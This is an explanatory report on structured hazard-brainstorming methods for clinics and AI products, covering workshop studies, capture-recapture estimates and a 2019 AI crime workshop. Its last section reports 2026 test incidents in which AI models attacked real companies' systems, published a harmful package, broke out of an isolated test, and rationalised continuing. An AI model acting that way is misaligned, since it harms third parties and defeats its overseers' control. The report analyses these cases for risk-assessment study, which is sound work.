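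The SWIFT team identified 61 risks in two hours and the HFMEA team identified 72 in six, though the HFMEA team also had to rate its risks and examine causes. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the HFMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA team rated most serious and chose to analyse further, none had a full match on the SWIFT list and five had a partial match. The seven that the SWIFT team missed included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose.

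The two teams differed in membership and time as well as technique, so their results don't establish that HFMEA is the better method. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied the same failure-mode method to the same process, and the two lists had only a few risks in common. Much of the difference in results may therefore come from who was on each team.

Both teams also missed known hazards. Investigations of past incidents and interviews with staff had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Both lists also largely omitted the choice and checking of the machines that measure blood clotting, and the suitability of the clinics' premises. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood. Several of these gaps probably arose because the diagram showed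 only a sequence of tasks under the service's own control, which left out the boundaries with other organisations and anything that was not a step.

A structured method can exclude a hazard that someone has already raised. Members of the HFMEA team brought up patients' understanding of their treatment in general, but the group set the issue aside because it did not fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. An AI developer whose diagram covers only its own model and servers could lose hazards in the same way, such as those that arise when another company connects the model to its payment system.

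The participants noticed little of this. All five people in the SWIFT workshop said that it had identified the most serious hazards in patients' care. *Electronic Brainstorming* describes a similar "illusion of productivity", in which people believe that group brainstorming works better than it does. Potts and colleagues are inconsistent about whether participants thought the workshops had revealed anything new. They write that only HFMEA participants thought so, but their table shows all five SWIFT participants and four of the five HFMEA participants answering yes. In any case, the question was only about hazards new to the participants.

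### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked. Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many defects remain after several reviewers have separately inspected a document.

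Suppose two independent teams list 40 and 30 hazards, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the hazards there are, then its own 30 hazards are 30% of the total, and the total is 100. In general:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number in common

If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so about 42 remain to be found.

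Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula that is more reliable for small numbers, and counted each partial match as half a match. They estimated that the clinic had 190 risks. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so roughly 80 would be missing from both.

The estimate depends on the teams being independent and on every hazard being about equally easy to find, and probably neither is true. Suppose there are 150 hazards, 30 conspicuous and 120 obscure. Each team finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the obscure ones, which is 24 of each, so each list has 48 hazards. On average, the lists will share about 19 conspicuous hazards and five obscure ones, or 24 in total. The formula gives 48 × 48 / 24 = 96, which is 54 too few. The overlap consists mainly of conspicuous hazards, so it makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

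Hazards that neither team can see do not affect the calculation. If the clinic had another 50 risks outside the diagram, the two lists would not have changed and the estimate would still have been 190. Novel hazards are especially likely to be in this group. Two teams of AI engineers who have read the same papers and incident reports will tend to think of the same hazards, and the more their lists agree, the lower the estimate of what they have missed.

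A large overlap between the two teams' lists is therefore weak evidence that they are complete, while a small one is a good reason to keep looking. A company could find more hazards by giving the second team a different description of the system and choosing members with different backgrounds. The estimate would then be less useful, because teams that look in different places find fewer hazards in common, which can make the formula overestimate the total. For a company worried about novel hazards, the extra entries on the second list matter more than an accurate total.

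## Trials and cases of brainstorming about AI risks

Few researchers have tested structured brainstorming on AI products. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams discussed a companion chatbot that offers emotional support, and others discussed a system that monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants. Each team had four to seven people, partly to limit production blocking. The teams listed their product's possible benefits and risks, grouped them, and proposed ways to reduce the risks.

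Each team used one of three methods. In the Futures Wheel, people write a trend in the middle of a page, such as companion chatbots becoming mainstream, and ask "what happens next?" They put the answers in a ring around the trend, then ask the same question about each one until they have three rings. For example, people might confide in chatbots, then see less of their friends, and then have nobody to turn to when the company closes the service. In Empathy Mapping, a team imagines a person the product affects and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Each team using this method did so for one person they could relate to and one they could not. The remaining teams had a blank canvas with minimal guidance.

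### Adding an AI assistant

Half the teams also had an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that could give hints, suggest risks, group ideas and look up past AI incidents. An earlier version offered an idea every five to seven minutes without being asked, which people found intrusive, so the final version responded only when asked.

Teams with the assistant listed 48% more ideas about the chatbot, but this figure combines benefits, risks and mitigations. They listed 96 risks, only 20% more than the 80 listed by teams without it. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42.

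Five raters from law and AI engineering then scored each idea. They rated the assisted teams' chatbot risks as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of five) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel (1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale). For the kidney system, the assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product, but the difference in novelty was again not statistically significant.

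The assistant's design may partly explain this. Its instructions were to sort risks into six categories from an existing taxonomy and to look for gaps in familiar areas such as privacy breaches and job losses. Its incident search could only find harms that had already happened. These features help a team cover known hazards but, like a checklist, are weaker when the hazard is new. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people came up with themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while the assistant's mostly concerned the model's capabilities. They based this on reading the ideas and did not measure it. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, which might do better.

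Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that under pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said". Participants preferred to use it for organising ideas and supplying facts, and several wanted it to take notes. These uses seem safer when searching for new hazards, because they leave people more time to think without directing them towards known risks.

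The assistant also left people less anxious about the chatbot after discussing it, more confident in their ability to assess its risks, and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Greater confidence is not necessarily a good result, because the risks that assisted teams found were no more novel. People in the London clinic workshops were also confident that they had found the most serious hazards, but they had missed several known ones.

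### Results by method

Govers and colleagues report that the structured methods clearly outperformed the blank canvas. This table gives the raters' average scores for risks, combining teams with and without the assistant. The chatbot counts appear to include risks from earlier design workshops, since they add up to more than the main workshops produced.

| Product and method | Risks listed | Plausibility (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) | Severity (1–5) |
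|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot:** blank canvas | 67 | 3.72 | 1.79 | 3.34 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 1.83 | 3.40 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 1.71 | 3.44 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 1.80 | 3.46 |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 1.90 | 3.61 |
| **Kidney system:** Futures Wheel, first ring | 14 | 3.79 | 1.93 | 3.95 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 14 | 3.68 | 1.89 | 3.88 |
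| Futures Wheel, third ring | 6 | 2.72 | 1.84 | 3.52 |
| Empathy Mapping | 54 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 3.30 |

For the chatbot, only Empathy Mapping did clearly better than the blank canvas on quality. The Futures Wheel produced more risks, but the raters found them about as novel and no more plausible. For the kidney system, the Futures Wheel instead scored higher than Empathy Mapping on novelty and severity. No team discussed the kidney system with a blank canvas, so that half of the study cannot show whether structure helped.

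The main difficulty is that the ten main workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and assistance, so each combination had only one team. If the Empathy Mapping team without the assistant happened to include someone who knew an unusual amount about loneliness, the effect on its score could look like an effect of the method. The statistical analysis does not solve this problem, because it compares ratings of individual ideas, and ideas from the same team are not independent.

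Two of the rules also made it harder for teams to record strange ideas. In the Futures Wheel, a team could add an idea to the first ring only if everyone agreed that it was plausible. One sceptic could therefore veto a novel hazard and any consequences the team might have added in the outer rings. Structured brainstorming is supposed to prevent such early criticism. The organisers also asked all the teams for risks that a developer could realistically address, and showed them the criteria that the raters would use. These instructions suit a product review, but they discourage people from naming a hazard that nobody yet knows how to fix.

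### Simulated stakeholders

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried replacing the people in the early part of the process. Their program starts with five general roles, such as developer and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other people who affect the product or are affected by it, and the program repeats this with the new roles. It then links the roles into a network. Each simulated stakeholder sees the risks suggested by the stakeholders with links leading to it, then suggests its own.

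The program can rank the risks by who raised them. One ranking favours risks raised by stakeholders with many links. Another uses betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. A parent might score highly by connecting a group of teachers with a group of software designers. Zhou and colleagues expected such go-betweens to notice risks that neither group would see alone.

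For the companion chatbot, they compared the program with simpler uses of language models. On a five-point scale, novelty was 3.48 for the network ranked by betweenness, 2.98 for a group of simulated stakeholders without the network, and 2.32 for a single model answering as an expert.

These scores do not measure whether the network found hazards that practitioners had missed. The raters had scored 244 risks from practitioners' workshops. Zhou and colleagues looked for generated risks that meant the same thing as one of these, and evaluated the systems using only the 108 human risks (44%) that had a match. A generated hazard that no practitioner had thought of would have no match and so no score, however good it was. The results therefore show that the network was better at reproducing the practitioners' more imaginative ideas, but leave open whether it could go beyond them. None of the systems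 reproduced the other 136 human risks, which suggests that replacing the human workshop would mean missing many risks.

The 244 risks may not all be human ideas either. Govers and colleagues ran only five of their chatbot workshops without an AI assistant, and the risks came from eight of the chatbot workshops, so some of those eight probably had an assistant.

The raters also used "novel" loosely in one of the examples. The simulated parent's suggestion that users could come to rely on the chatbot too much, at the expense of real relationships, got the top score for novelty, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already documented this harm.

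In a separate study, they tested whether the generated risks could help people brainstorm. They recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Each team read a list of risks before using the Futures Wheel. Five randomly chosen teams read a list from the practitioners' workshops, and the other six read a list of the same length from the network.

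| Average per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the network's list named more socioeconomic and environmental harms than the other teams (5.6 against 2.4 per team) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 against none), but slightly fewer privacy and security risks. These counts are more useful evidence than the scores from the matching exercise, because people could add risks that were on neither list.

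However, the study is small, and Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for the difference and no ratings of the teams' ideas. The wording of the lists may also have affected the results. The practitioners' list had some vague entries, such as "Possibilities of scams", while the network's list more often described what might go wrong and whom it might hurt. Asking "what happens next?" is easier when an entry describes a specific event, so a facilitator might get the same benefit by rewriting the practitioners' entries more specifically. Since every team had a list, the study cannot show whether people would have found more unusual risks without one.

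Neither research team checked whether the risks later occurred. Raters can judge whether an idea sounds plausible or imaginative, but neither quality shows that a hazard is real, and real hazards can sound absurd. Companion chatbots are also a poor test of brainstorming about hazards without precedent, because they already have a record of harm, including romance fraud. Their risks differ greatly from the catastrophic risks that concern frontier developers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

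### A 2019 workshop and what happened next

Old workshops offer a different kind of evidence because their lists can be compared with later events. In February 2019, researchers at University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. The 31 delegates came from universities, companies, the police, defence and government. The organisers had collected examples of such crimes from research, news and fiction, and briefed the delegates on four themes, including fake content and autonomous vehicles. Small groups then rated the crimes on the organisers' list, plus any they thought of themselves, for harm, profit to the criminal, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop.

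The workshop had prepared sections and prompts, but it was only partly brainstorming because groups judged the crimes as they went along. The final list of 18 categories does not separate the delegates' ideas from the organisers'.

Six categories received the highest overall ratings: audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation ranked first, and criminals have since made wide use of cloned voices and faces. Driverless vehicles do not appear to have become a comparable threat, but the delegates were looking up to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to judge that rating wrong.

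Cyberattacks using machine learning were only in the middle group, partly because delegates were unsure whether criminals could carry them out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the company's own models. The delegates had named the broad hazard, but they had imagined systems that learn by trial and error to probe many targets at once. They had no category for criminals misusing a general-purpose assistant that millions of other people use for ordinary work. A company that prepared for the hazard as the delegates imagined it would have watched for specialised attack software and might have overlooked misuse of its own product.

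The delegates' predictions about blackmail had a similar gap. They expected criminals to search large amounts of personal data for secrets, and perhaps to fabricate evidence. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, which reports on a later workshop, describes offenders who turn innocent photographs of children into fake explicit images and use them for blackmail. The 2019 list included fabricated evidence but had no category for AI-made sexual images of children. The delegates tended to rate crimes against individuals, such as stalking, lower than crimes that could affect many people. They may have underestimated how easily AI would let offenders repeat a crime against one person after another.

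The successful predictions mostly extended things people could already see in 2019. Deepfakes existed, phishing was common, and a story about a new AI text generator broke during the workshop. The organisers thought current events, including worries about election interference, had influenced the ratings. The high rating for driverless vehicles followed several years of terrorist attacks using ordinary vehicles. This looks like the availability bias that IEC 31010 warns about, although for fake content the news was a good guide.

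This workshop was also chosen with hindsight. It is interesting now partly because some of its entries resemble later events, and workshops whose predictions did not come true are easier to forget. Broad categories make matches more likely, since almost any computer crime involving AI could count as a "learning-based cyber attack". A fairer test would collect many dated lists, decide in advance what counts as a match, and count the false alarms and the harms that nobody listed.

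### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett suggested that companies discuss emergencies such as a model "escaping" into the internet. They offered this as an example, not as the result of a recorded workshop, and the idea was already familiar from fiction and AI safety research. Three years later, several models reached external systems during tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises where a model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests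 had noticed. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one and attacked it instead. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

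"Escaping" is a poor description of these events. Anthropic said in July that none of the models had deliberately tried to leave the test environment. It contrasted them with OpenAI's models, which had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That is much closer to an escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

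A company that had planned for an escape would probably still have checked that its test environment was sealed, and a thorough check would have found the open connection whether or not staff expected a model to look for a way out. Naming a broad hazard can therefore lead to a useful precaution even if people are wrong about its causes. But an escape plan that covered only a model defeating its restraints would have missed these cases, which involved no restraints.

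The causes inside the models were harder to foresee. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had changed its assessment. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete even with full records of what had happened, and a workshop held beforehand would have had much less information.

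Anthropic had seen milder versions of both behaviours in earlier models, and misconfigured computers are not new. But Anthropic writes that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.

Some of the prompts in the 2023 review would have brought a group closer to these causes than the word "escape" would have. For a fishbone diagram about a model avoiding shutdown, Koessler and Schuett suggest asking how the evaluation process might contribute and whether there are times when nobody is checking what the model does. In July, Anthropic listed real-time monitoring and checks of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

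A scenario matrix could have come even closer if a facilitator had used two questions as its axes: whether the test computer is connected to the internet, and whether the model's instructions state that it is.

| | The model is told it is connected | The model is told it is isolated |
|---|---|---|
| **The computer is connected** | The model knows that its actions could affect real systems | The model may treat real systems as part of the exercise |
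| **The computer is isolated** | The model may waste time looking for a connection | The test works as intended |

The top right box describes the start of the incidents, and a group that reached it would have had a good chance of working out the rest. But this matrix was drawn up after the incidents. A facilitator in 2025 could have crossed hundreds of other pairs of questions, and would have had little reason to doubt that a supposedly isolated computer was isolated.
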